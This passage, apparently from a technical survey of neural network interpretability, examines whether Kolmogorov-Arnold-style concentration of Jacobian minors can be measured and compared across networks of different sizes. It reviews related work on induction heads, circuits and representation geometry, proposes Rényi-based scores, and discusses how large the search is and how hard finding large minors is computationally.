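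Trott also asks what it means for two models to have the same mechanism, and proposes five kinds of correspondence. Components in two models may perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to the same geometric structure in the weights or activations. Trott considers only the shared function strictly necessary. The other four describe how far the similarity goes, and a finding can generalize in one respect but not another.

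To try out the framework, Trott examined attention heads in Pythia, a family of open language models that differ in size but share their training data. These models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). An attention head moves information between tokens, and for each token it distributes a total weight of one over that token and the earlier ones. A 1-back head puts most of this weight on the token immediately before. For a text of n tokens, Trott scored head h by its average weight on the previous token:

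R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A_h(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n,

where A_h(i, j) is the weight that the head gives to token j when processing token i. Trott computed this score on sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points in training, for models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. There were nine models of each size, trained from different random seeds.

The timing was very consistent across models. Strong 1-back attention usually emerged around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models, with only the training step as a predictor, explained 95% of the variance in the highest score per model. The trajectories of two models correlated at 0.99 on average if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes. In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply to a higher peak.

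The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they showed only a modest tendency to form in the middle layers. When Trott used a different score, the timing results held up but the position results did not.

Curves that start low and rise once will correlate to some extent, so the shared onset is better evidence than the correlations. But the shared onset may reflect the common training data more than a general property of transformers. Trott acknowledges that the test covers only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. It therefore leaves out function, the one correspondence Trott considers essential.

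Another possible objection is that 1-back heads are too simple and the models too similar for the test to mean much. Trott replies that if mechanisms generalize at all, they should do so here, so the experiment sets a minimum requirement. Trott also considers whether automated tools will make generalization unnecessary by letting researchers repeat the search in every new model, but thinks researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other to interpret the results. Jacobian minors don't allow this approach anyway, because nobody can search even one large model exhaustively.

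If minor concentration behaves like 1-back attention, researchers could use small networks to work out when in training to look for it in a larger model, but not which layer to look in.

### Induction heads and the limits of correlation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, still lists scalability and generalizability among the field's open problems. Researchers have tested several findings from small models in larger ones, with mixed results.

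Induction heads are a well-known example. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "B" came after "A" earlier in the text, the head makes "B" more likely the next time "A" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. For small models with only attention layers, the evidence included experiments that disabled the heads. For large models, it was mainly correlational, and the paper warned that other factors could explain the correlations.

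*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that this warning was justified. The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. It tested few-shot learning on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task. In each prompt, the model had to infer the task from ten solved examples and answer a new question. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average.

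Disabling the induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, which appeared to confirm the earlier proposal. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have high function vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. The two kinds of heads had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

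Average induction scores differed little between small and large models. Induction heads were present at every size, but their contribution to few-shot learning changed.

The failure is only partial because the 2022 paper measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, disabling induction heads hurt in-context learning more than disabling function vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the apparent contradiction to the choice of measure.

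Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads only around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. If so, a small or briefly trained network may reveal an early form of a mechanism that larger networks later replace.

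For KA geometry, the lesson is that finding concentrated minors in a large model would not establish that they matter there.

### Circuits in larger models

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behavior on a particular task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early attempt to find one in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, as it answered multiple-choice questions. Three existing techniques worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the letter of the correct answer. The researchers explained some of these heads partly by a feature that represents an item's place in a list. But when they tested this explanation on a wider range of prompts, including some with random answer labels, it covered only part of what the heads did.

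Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had more success by directly comparing models of different sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance with no more than 5% of its connections.

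They analyzed one task in the most detail. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

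Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the larger models depend on the same steps. For each connection between steps, they disabled the relevant heads and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could have influenced the next step. These heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and more than 70% in the final step. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the percentages stayed stable during training.

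The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The larger models used an additional type of head to detect repeated names. The sequence of steps carried over between sizes even though the components changed. Minor concentration doesn't refer to particular neurons either, so it may be more likely to transfer than a claim about specific components.

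The same study also shows that a component can behave the same way in two models but have opposite effects on performance. In the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2, copy suppression heads made the correct name less likely, which hurt performance, whereas in Pythia they mostly make the wrong name less likely, which helps. A researcher who identified these heads by their behavior alone would have found them in both models and could easily have assumed that they affected performance in the same way.

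Tigges and colleagues acknowledge limits to this success. All the models belong to one family, with the same training data and similar architectures. The tasks also had to be simple enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. Choosing tasks that small models can do may therefore favor tasks that models of different sizes solve in similar ways.

The smallest models can also be misleading. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learned the task with the two names, so Tigges and colleagues left it out of that comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares five Pythia models on a different task and reports that this model reached only 30–67% accuracy, while the four larger models reached at least 92.9%. Several of its other measurements also diverged in the smallest model. Similarly, the four-neuron xor networks fitted their target too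 poorly for concentration to become noticeable. A comparison across sizes should therefore start from the smallest network that performs the task well.

### Geometry in larger models

Circuits describe particular components, whereas minor concentration is a statistic about a whole layer. Studies of other geometric statistics are closer precedents.

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. The average representations of the classes move toward the corners of a symmetric simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) studies neural collapse in language models, where each possible next token is a class. A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, and a language model's vocabulary contains far more tokens than its representations have dimensions. The class averages therefore can't form this simplex, and researchers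 have to choose a substitute pattern before they can test for collapse. How much they can infer about the original finding from a positive result depends on which substitute they choose.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's representations effectively use. They ran 15,000 text sequences through each model, collected the final-layer representation of the last token, and computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

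RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This measure equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly across them. Like the participation ratio, it reduces a long list of numbers to a measure of how concentrated they are. But it doesn't depend on the neuron basis, as the participation ratio does, so its success in large models is only indirect evidence that minors would work there too.

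The effective rank followed the same sequence in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in 1- and 7-billion-parameter models from OLMo-2, a separate open family trained on different data. It fell quickly at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The shape of the curve transferred rather than its values, because the maximum of RankMe, the measure of effective rank used here, depends on the size of the representation. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model went through further expansion and compression late in training, so the sequence does not always end after three phases.

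The phases also coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. Their predictions matched the statistics of short phrases in the training data most closely toward the end of the expansion. Most of their improvement on a test of factual questions came during the later compression. Li and colleagues describe these links as mainly correlational.

One study that found three phases in how a language model's representation changes during training went further than most of the other studies in looking for a cause. Its toy model, a linear feature extractor with a linear classifier, reproduced all three phases when some classes were more frequent than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was removed, the representation only expanded and leveled off. Language model training meets both conditions, since some tokens are much more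 common than others and the vocabulary is larger than the representation. The toy model is far simpler than a transformer, so this doesn't prove that the cause is the same, but it gives a specific reason to expect the phases in models that nobody has measured.

Premise 2 needs similar support. Freedman and Mulligan measured how the pattern changes with the difficulty of the target, but not with input dimension or depth. The digit classifiers differ from the xor networks in both of these and in the task, so comparing the two studies can't separate their effects.

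A stricter test of transfer is to predict a measurement in a large model before making it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs used trends fitted to small models to predict four interpretability metrics for a model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the four predictions were accurate within tight bounds. The company had trained these models to route their outputs through concepts that people can understand, so the metrics reflect something the training encouraged. Minor concentration arises without that encouragement and may follow a less regular trend.

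The same procedure would still suit KA geometry. Researchers could measure concentration in fully connected networks of several sizes on one task, fit a trend, and publish a predicted range for a larger network before measuring it. They can't fit that trend to the existing results, because the networks with 4 to 32 neurons learned a different task from those with 64 to 256.

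## Comparing minor concentration between networks of different size

The participation ratio is unsuitable for fitting a trend across network sizes because its maximum grows with the number of minors, so the same value means different things at different sizes.

If K minors are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is √K, so the squared ratio can be read as an effective number of active minors. Fernández and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks, each examined at one input. Network A has two minors, both equal to 1. Network B has 16 minors, of which two equal 1 and the others are 0. Both have a ratio of √2, or two effective minors. Yet concentration is as low as possible in network A, where all the minors are active, and high in network B, where only an eighth are.

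### The Rényi-based scores

Fernández and colleagues propose a family of scores that run from 0 to 1 in every network. At a given input, they divide each absolute minor by the sum of all of them. The results p₁, …, p_N add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the N minors. The Rényi entropy measures how spread out this distribution is:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α

The order α is a setting that has nothing to do with the size of the minors. At order 1, which requires taking a limit, the formula gives the more familiar Shannon entropy. For every positive order, the entropy reaches its maximum, log N, only when all the minors are equal. It is 0 when a single minor carries the whole total. The Rényi divergence from the uniform distribution is the shortfall from the maximum, log N − H_α. Dividing the shortfall by its own largest value, log N, gives the score:

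C_α = 1 − H_α / log N

At order 2, the score is a function of the participation ratio (PR). The sum of the pᵢ² is the sum of the squared minors divided by the square of the sum of the absolute minors, which is 1/PR². The entropy is therefore 2 log(PR), and

C₂ = 1 − 2 log(PR) / log(N).

Network A scores 1 − log 2/log 2 = 0, and network B scores 1 − log 2/log 16 = 0.75.

Low orders give more weight to small minors, and the infinite order depends only on the largest one. Order 0 depends only on how many minors are exactly zero, which makes it useless for GELU networks. GELU's slope is exactly zero only where a neuron's total is about −0.75, so almost no input produces a zero minor.

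### Scores for 8 and 32 neurons

Fernández and colleagues repeated the xor experiment and computed the scores at 1,024 test points per seed. The table shows the averages before and after training. The last column gives the trained participation ratio divided by the untrained one, which is how Freedman and Mulligan normalize it.

| Neurons | Minor size | Maximum PR | PR before → after | Order-2 score before → after | PR after ÷ before |
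|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4.90 | 3.63 → 3.09 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.17 | 5.87 → 3.79 | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.48 | 4.56 → 2.99 | 0.26 → 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 1 | 9.80 | 7.59 → 4.18 | 0.11 → 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 2 | 38.57 | 25.68 → 5.92 | 0.11 → 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 3 | 70.43 | 42.17 → 4.94 | 0.12 → 0.64 | 0.12 |

Training raised the score for both widths and all three minor sizes, and the same was true at orders 1/2, 1 and infinity. With 32 neurons and minors of size 3, the infinite-order score rose from 0.32 to 0.76. The largest minor's typical share of the total therefore grew from about 0.3% to about an eighth, which is still far from the ideal of a single active minor.

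The wider networks also learned the task better. Their average test R² was 0.93, compared with 0.60 for the narrow ones, which ranged from 0.39 to 0.76 across seeds. The differences between widths in the table therefore combine the effect of size with the effect of learning the task better.

### Near-dead neurons

With 32 neurons, the order-2 score for size-3 minors rose above 0.5 at pass 52, peaked at 0.66 at pass 238 and fell to 0.64 by the end, while performance kept improving. The number of near-dead neurons, whose input weights were close to zero, peaked at 13 at about the same time and fell to 5 by the end.

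Dead neurons raise the score without contributing to the input-dependent pattern of KA geometry. But if 13 neurons are dead and the minors of the other 19 are all equal, the score is only 0.19, so dead neurons alone cannot explain the peak.

The timing also seems to suggest that near-dead neurons didn't cause most of the rise, because about 70% of the rise to the peak had taken place by pass 52, before any neuron counted as near-dead. But the threshold for counting them is very strict, at a hundred-millionth of the layer's largest weight. A neuron whose weights have shrunk to a hundredth of the others' already has very small minors, so shrinking weights could have contributed much earlier.

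Near-dead neurons may explain why the score peaks and then falls. Leaving them out reduces the number of minors and therefore the maximum entropy. Calculated from the average counts, the score for the remaining neurons is about 0.58 at the peak and 0.61 at the end. By this rough estimate, concentration among the remaining neurons was still rising slightly while the published score fell.

Fernández and colleagues report that neurons becoming active again did not cause the decline, because the share of neurons with nearly flat slopes kept growing until the end. This check covers the slopes but not the weights, and by their own count, about eight neurons per network regained larger weights after the peak.

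A high score is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also report how many neurons are near-dead. They could exclude the rows that Freedman and Mulligan call consistently zero. In a network with one hidden layer, they could also compute the score for the minors of the weight matrix alone. Those minors do not depend on the input, so comparing the two scores would indicate how much the slopes contribute.

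### Normalizing by the starting value or by the range

Dividing by the value at initialization works well for comparing targets at a single width, because Freedman and Mulligan's networks shared their starting weights and so had the same divisor. Across widths, however, the range of the normalized ratio changes. A participation ratio cannot fall below 1, so the normalized ratio cannot fall below 1 divided by the starting value. For size-3 minors in the table, this limit is 0.22 with 8 neurons and 0.02 with 32. The narrow networks therefore cannot reach the wide networks' value of 0.12, whatever they learn.

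The Rényi-based score has the same endpoints for every network, but untrained networks of different widths still start with different scores. For minors of size 3, untrained networks score 0.26 with 8 neurons and 0.12 with 32, even though their effective minors make up almost the same share of the total (37% and 36%). The difference comes from the logarithm in the score. If the effective minors are a share s of all N minors, the order-2 score is log(1/s)/log(N), which shrinks as N grows for a fixed s. For example, when s is 1/8, the score is 0.75 with 16 minors and 0.24 with 4,960.

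Ecologists have the same difficulty when they measure how evenly a community is divided among its species. One common index divides the logarithm of the effective number of species by the logarithm of the actual number. This index equals 1 minus the score used here. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, tabulates communities whose effective number of species is half the actual number. The index rises from 0.5 for 4 species to 0.75 for 16 and 0.89 for 512. Jost argues that relative measures like this one cannot and should not stay constant when a community is replicated.

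Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, treat that constancy as desirable, though they concede that the requirement is debatable for some applications. They want a measure to stay the same when a list of values is joined to a copy of itself, so that lists of different lengths can be compared. Of the 15 measures they examined, only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, met this and their five other criteria. The Hoyer measure failed only the copying test, and it nearly passes for long lists. It rescales the participation ratio without a logarithm:

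(√N − PR) / (√N − 1)

Computed from the averages in the table, the untrained networks' Hoyer scores at size 3 are 0.45 and 0.41, much closer together than their Rényi-based scores. However, the Hoyer measure hardly distinguishes between highly concentrated networks when N is large. With 10¹⁵ minors, a network with a hundred effective minors and one with a million both score above 0.9999.

Widening a network can change its minor concentration without changing the function it computes. Suppose we split each neuron of a trained 8-neuron network into two identical neurons and halve their output weights. The new 16-neuron network computes the same function. The entries of its Jacobian are copies of the old ones, but any size-3 minor that includes both neurons of an identical pair is zero, which affects 112 of the 560 groups of three neurons. The order-2 score falls from 0.47 to 0.33. If we instead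 add eight dead neurons to the original network, the function again stays the same, but the score rises to 0.66.

The rise meets one of Hurley and Rickard's criteria for sparsity measures, that adding zeros should increase sparsity. For KA geometry, the rise is a drawback, because a wide network with many unused neurons will look more concentrated than a narrow one that works in the same way. Dead neurons don't change the raw participation ratio, but splitting the neurons raises it from about 3 to 8.5. None of these measures can therefore distinguish a change in geometry from a change in width without further information about the neurons.

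### Initialization, minor size and number of inputs

The scores also help to compare the two xor experiments, which used different initialization schemes. Freedman and Mulligan's average ratios for size 3 and 32 neurons convert to order-2 scores that rise from about 0.22 to 0.35 with training, while the scores in the repetition rise from 0.12 to 0.64. Dividing both trained ratios by Freedman and Mulligan's starting ratio gives 0.60 for their experiment and 0.18 for the repetition, compared with 0.60 and 0.12 when each is divided by its own starting ratio. Most of the disagreement is therefore between the trained networks, although the initialization may have influenced how they trained.

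How even the minors are before training depends partly on the typical size of the totals that enter the activation function, and this size differs between studies. It was about 0.58 in Freedman and Mulligan's networks. Fernández and colleagues used orthogonal initialization, which gives each column of the weight matrix a length of 1 regardless of the number of neurons, so their typical totals were about 0.35 with 8 neurons and 0.18 with 32. In the digit classifiers of Vanherreweghe and colleagues, the initial weights and normalized pixels imply typical totals of about 1.4.

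The random matrices that Freedman proposed as a baseline don't depend on the initialization scheme, but their score still varies with matrix size. For minors of size 1, a matrix with independent Gaussian entries has an order-2 score of about 0.14 with 8 neurons and 3 inputs, and about 0.10 with 32 neurons.

Comparisons between minor sizes have a similar problem, because even an ideal Kolmogorov-Arnold map has a different score at each size. With three inputs, its Jacobian has at most one nonzero entry in each column. If it has three nonzero entries, equal in magnitude and in different rows, then three minors of size 1, three of size 2 and one of size 3 are nonzero. With 32 neurons, the order-2 scores for these sizes are 0.76, 0.85 and 1, respectively. A lower score at size 1 than at size 3 is therefore partly a result of the measure itself.

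The number of inputs matters even more. A digit image has 784 pixels, and an ideal map for that many inputs needs at least 1,569 hidden neurons. With this minimum, and again with equal entries in different rows, the map has about 80 million nonzero minors of size 3 and an order-2 score of 0.53. The trained xor networks score higher, at 0.64, although they are far from ideal.

The digit classifiers are too narrow to meet the theorem's condition, so this ideal cannot serve as their reference point. The wider classifiers were more concentrated relative to their untrained states, but the same trend would appear if more of their neurons were unused. Counting the near-dead neurons at each width would help distinguish this explanation from a real change in geometry.

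## Choosing layer pairs and minor sizes

A concentration score describes the minors of one size in one Jacobian, so a researcher has to choose a layer pair and a minor size before computing it. There are few choices in the xor networks, which have one hidden layer, three possible minor sizes and at most 4,960 minors of each size. A large model has far more combinations than anyone could try.

### The size of the search

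In a transformer with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, the residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position, and every block adds its output to it. We can read this vector before the first block and after each of the 32 blocks, which gives 33 places and 33·32/2 = 528 pairs of an earlier and a later place. At a single token position, each pair has a 4,096-by-4,096 Jacobian, and derivatives between different positions would add many more Jacobians. The table shows how many minors one such Jacobian has, and how long a computer would need to calculate them all at a trillion per second.

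| Minor size | Minors in one Jacobian | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | less than a second |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 70 seconds |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 years |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 million years |

At that speed, the size-2 minors of all 528 pairs would take about ten hours for one data point. The minors of all sizes in a single Jacobian number about 10²⁴⁶⁴. For comparison, the first hidden layer of the widest digit classifier has about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ minors of size 3. (Vanherreweghe and colleagues give a figure ten times higher, which appears to be a slip.)

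The Jacobians are manageable to compute, but the minors cause an explosion in computation. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to everything before it. That is one row of the Jacobian, so a full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes per data point. Each pass also gives the derivatives with respect to all earlier places in the residual stream, so 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 passes per data point cover all 528 pairs.

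### Why adjacent layers do not settle distant ones

It would save work if the 32 pairs of neighboring places determined the other 496. For the Jacobians, they do. If B is the Jacobian of an earlier map and A the Jacobian of the map that follows it, the chain rule gives AB for the two together. The minors obey a similar rule, the Cauchy-Binet formula, which Anari and Vuong (2020) use in *An Extension of Plücker Relations with Applications to Subdeterminant Maximization*. Applied to a submatrix, it reads

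det (AB)_{I,J} = Σ_K det A_{I,K} · det B_{K,J}

Here I is a group of k outputs, J is a group of k inputs, and K runs over all groups of k neurons in the layer between. The minor matrix of the composed map is therefore the product of the two minor matrices. This holds only for signed minors, because positive and negative terms in the sum can cancel. The concentration measures use absolute values, so they discard the signs we would need to predict the result for the composed map.

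The prediction can fail badly, as with a 45-degree rotation of the plane and its inverse. All four entries of each matrix have absolute value 1/√2, so each has a participation ratio of 2 for size 1, the maximum. Their product is the identity matrix, which has two zero entries and a ratio of √2. The gap grows with width. In 4,096 dimensions, there is a rotation whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. It and its inverse both have a ratio of 4,096, but their product, the identity, has a ratio of 64.

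Concentration can also disappear. Suppose B has ones in its first row and zeros elsewhere, and A has ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. All the inputs feed a single middle neuron, which feeds all the outputs. With a width of 4,096, each matrix has a ratio of 64. Every entry of their product is 1, so the product's ratio is 4,096. Scores for adjacent layers therefore don't determine the score for a distant pair.

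Zero rows are easier to predict because, in a fully connected network, the last step in computing any Jacobian multiplies each row by the slope of the corresponding neuron. A neuron that is flat at some input therefore has a near-zero row whichever earlier layer we start from, and one forward pass is enough to find it. If only r neurons in a layer between the two have nonzero slope at that input, every minor larger than r × r is zero.

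### Starting from the input

Freedman defined the search for any pair of layers, called the resulting family of Jacobians "huge", and suggested beginning with those that start at the input. This follows from the Kolmogorov-Arnold proof, where the inner map prepares the raw data for later steps, so a map that starts from the raw data is a natural place to look for similar preparation. Freedman expected the concentration to appear in some initial segment of the network, perhaps reaching the second-to-last layer. In the transformer above, considering only pairs that start at the input reduces their number from 528 to 32.

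The restriction could miss the kind of structure that motivated the search. In the thought experiment about a face, the concentrated minors belong to the map from a layer of line neurons to the next layer of feature neurons. The concentration could be strong in that map but not appear in the map from the input, because of the product rule.

This problem already arises in the digit classifiers. Vanherreweghe and colleagues found a weaker signal in the second hidden layer, but they measured it from the input. The map from the first hidden layer to the second could be highly concentrated and still give a weak signal when combined with the map from the input to the first. This would be easy to check because the Jacobian between neighboring layers of a fully connected network is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of that unit's activation function.

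A reasonable compromise is to measure all pairs that start from the input and all adjacent pairs. In the transformer, this requires 63 Jacobians, since the first pair belongs to both groups. These measurements would still miss a pattern that forms over several blocks in the middle of the model.

### How large the minors should be

In the xor networks, the effect of training grew with minor size, and in the digit classifiers it was stronger at size 2 than at size 1. Freedman and Mulligan describe the signal as increasing "as k grows toward n", where k is the minor size and n is the number of inputs. All their networks had three inputs, so this trend has two possible explanations. If the effect grows because larger minors multiply more slopes together, size 3 may be large enough in any network, but if the minors have to involve most of the inputs, size 3 is far too small for a layer with 4,096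 inputs.

Varying the number of inputs would help distinguish the two. A network with 8 inputs and 32 hidden neurons has about 77 million minors of all sizes at each data point, few enough to compute them all. The target would have to remain learnable, because the pattern also depends on its difficulty.

Each minor size k needs its own untrained baseline. Before training, Freedman and Mulligan's 32-neuron networks had participation ratios of 64%, 48% and 39% of the maximum for k = 1, 2 and 3, so their minors were already less even at larger sizes. An increase in unevenness with k is therefore not evidence of learning by itself.

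Some forms of coordination between neurons also don't show up in small minors. Suppose the responses of ten neurons to small changes always add up to zero, while any nine of them can vary independently. Every size-10 minor that uses these ten neurons is zero, but the smaller minors may look ordinary, so a search limited to size 3 would find nothing unusual.

The largest possible minors do not solve this problem. Two places in the residual stream have the same width, so their Jacobian is square and has only one minor of size 4,096, and concentration is meaningless for a single number. Sizes just below the maximum are more useful and can be computed. The minors of size n − k of an invertible n-by-n matrix are equal, up to sign and a common factor, to the size-k minors of its inverse, by an identity due to Jacobi. The common factor cancels in the participation ratio, so the ratio for size 4,095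 is the participation ratio of the entries of the inverse Jacobian, which a computer can find quickly. The sizes in the middle, which account for nearly all of the minors, remain infeasible to compute.

Freedman raises a more basic doubt, which came up in a conversation with the mathematician Boris Hanin. Research on neural collapse suggests that if an image classifier learns to recognize cows, sheep, pigs and horses, its second-to-last layer may place the four animals at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but these corners generally won't lie along the neuron axes. Information in the middle of a network may likewise be spread over many neurons, which would make minor concentration hard to detect, "at least for small" minors. Freedman adds that methods that make weights sparse during training may already favor the neuron axes, making concentration at larger sizes more likely.

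Larger minors would not help with the tetrahedron, although the qualification about size suggests they might reveal what small ones miss. If a layer's activity varies in only three directions, its Jacobian has rank at most 3, so every minor larger than 3×3 is zero. The remaining minors are spread out because the axes are wrong, and increasing k does not change the axes.

### Why large determinants overflow or vanish

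Vanherreweghe and colleagues stopped at size 3 partly to avoid numerical problems with larger determinants. Multiplying a Jacobian by a constant c multiplies its size-k minors by cᵏ, so a modest change in the Jacobian's scale greatly changes the minors when k is large.

Random matrices give an estimate of the minor size at which determinants overflow or underflow. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the typical magnitude of a k-by-k determinant (the root of its mean square) is √(k!)·sᵏ. With s = 1, this exceeds the largest number that standard double precision can hold, about 10³⁰⁸, just above k = 300. In a matrix of width 4,096 whose rows have length about 1, s is 1/64, and the determinants instead fall below the normal range of double precision at about k = 440. In single precision, which is common in machine learning, this happens at about k = 30.

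Fernández and colleagues store the slopes and minors on a logarithmic scale, so that a product of slopes becomes a sum and even the smallest minors stay representable. They also compute the minors of the weight matrix once for each state of the network and reuse them at every data point. This reuse depends on the formula for a single hidden layer, because in a composed map the slopes of the intermediate layers appear inside the sum over K and change with the input.

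Taking logarithms does not restore digits lost to rounding. For example, the determinant of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + 10⁻¹⁰) is 10⁻¹⁰, but single precision rounds the last entry to 1 and gives 0. This error most affects nearly proportional rows, which are also the ones that count as dependent zeros. The participation ratio is less sensitive to it because tiny minors hardly affect its sums.

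### How hard it is to find the largest minor

Some measures do not require every minor. The random rotation ratio depends on the largest minor, and the infinite-order Rényi score depends on the largest minor and the total. A search might seem able to find the largest minor without checking all the others.

In general, an efficient algorithm probably can't reliably find a matrix's largest minor of a given size, even approximately. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Di Summa, Eisenbrand and colleagues (2014), in *On largest volume simplices and sub-determinants*, studied how to choose the d columns with the largest determinant from a matrix with d rows and more than d columns. They proved that, for some constant c greater than 1, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of cᵈ of the largest determinant unless P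 = NP. Most experts doubt that P = NP, which would imply efficient algorithms for a large class of problems believed to have none.

They also summarize a similar result by Çivril and Magdon-Ismail, who considered choosing fewer columns so that the volume they span is as large as possible. By the Cauchy-Binet formula, the square of this volume is the sum of the squares of all the minors that use those columns. The task is therefore to find the heaviest column of the minor matrix, one of the patterns that Freedman recommended looking for. Computing the weight of one column is easy, but finding the heaviest is hard, even approximately.

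Changing the criterion doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. In *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2025) also find NP-hardness for a range of criteria for choosing representative columns.

These results concern minor sizes that grow with the matrix. For size 3, checking all the minors takes a number of steps proportional to the sixth power of the width, which counts as efficient in the theory. An exhaustive search at size 3 is impractical because there are 10²⁰ minors to check, not because of these theorems.

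A search with a weaker guarantee can avoid most of that work. Anari and Vuong start with k rows and k columns, replace up to two of them at a time, and keep a replacement if it increases the determinant enough. The result is within a factor of the largest determinant, and that factor depends only on k, not on the size of the matrix. For k = 3 and a width of 4,096, each step has about 200 million alternatives to check.

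The simplest search for a large minor, which replaces one row or column at a time, can fail completely. Anari and Vuong give the example of a diagonal matrix. If we choose rows and columns with the same indices, the minor is a product of diagonal entries, and replacing any single row or column makes it zero, so the search stops immediately, however small the minor is. The Jacobian of an ideal Kolmogorov-Arnold map is also diagonal once we remove its zero rows and reorder the rest, so this search would be least reliable where the Kolmogorov-Arnold pattern is strongest.

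The participation ratio uses the sum of the squared minors and the sum of their absolute values, not the largest minor. The sum of squares is easy to compute because, by the Cauchy-Binet formula, the sum of the squared size-k minors equals the sum of all products of k different squared singular values, which a computer can calculate without listing any minors. Singular values do not depend on the basis, so the ratio's sensitivity to the neuron axes comes entirely from the sum of the absolute values. The formula doesn't help with that sum, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample. Even though finding the largest minor is hard, estimating this sum may not be.

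### The comparison with circuit discovery

Searching for circuits poses a similar problem, because a researcher has to choose a small group of neurons from a vast number of possible groups. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyzed many versions of this search in fully connected networks. In one version, the task is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This is NP-hard, and it stays hard when the network is shallow. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still. The optimization versions, where the goal is to find the smallest such circuit, are also hard to approximate in all five of the ways they considered.

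An efficient algorithm can, however, always find a quasi-minimal circuit, which they define as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, though it may also contain superfluous neurons. They think this explains why a popular method that removes one component at a time often produces interesting circuits that are not minimal. Accepting a large minor instead of the largest is a similar compromise.

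Worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every network or matrix, but they don't show that trained networks are among the difficult cases. Di Summa and colleagues built their hard matrices from graphs, so that the largest determinant encodes the number of separate odd cycles in the graph. Ordinary training doesn't push a Jacobian toward that structure.

Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about circuits. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't match the model's behavior. Those failures might also be due to poor methods or vague goals, and they provide little information about minors.

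An incomplete search can establish that a very large minor exists, regardless of theoretical worst cases, but it can't rule one out because it may have stopped too early.

### Ways to narrow the search

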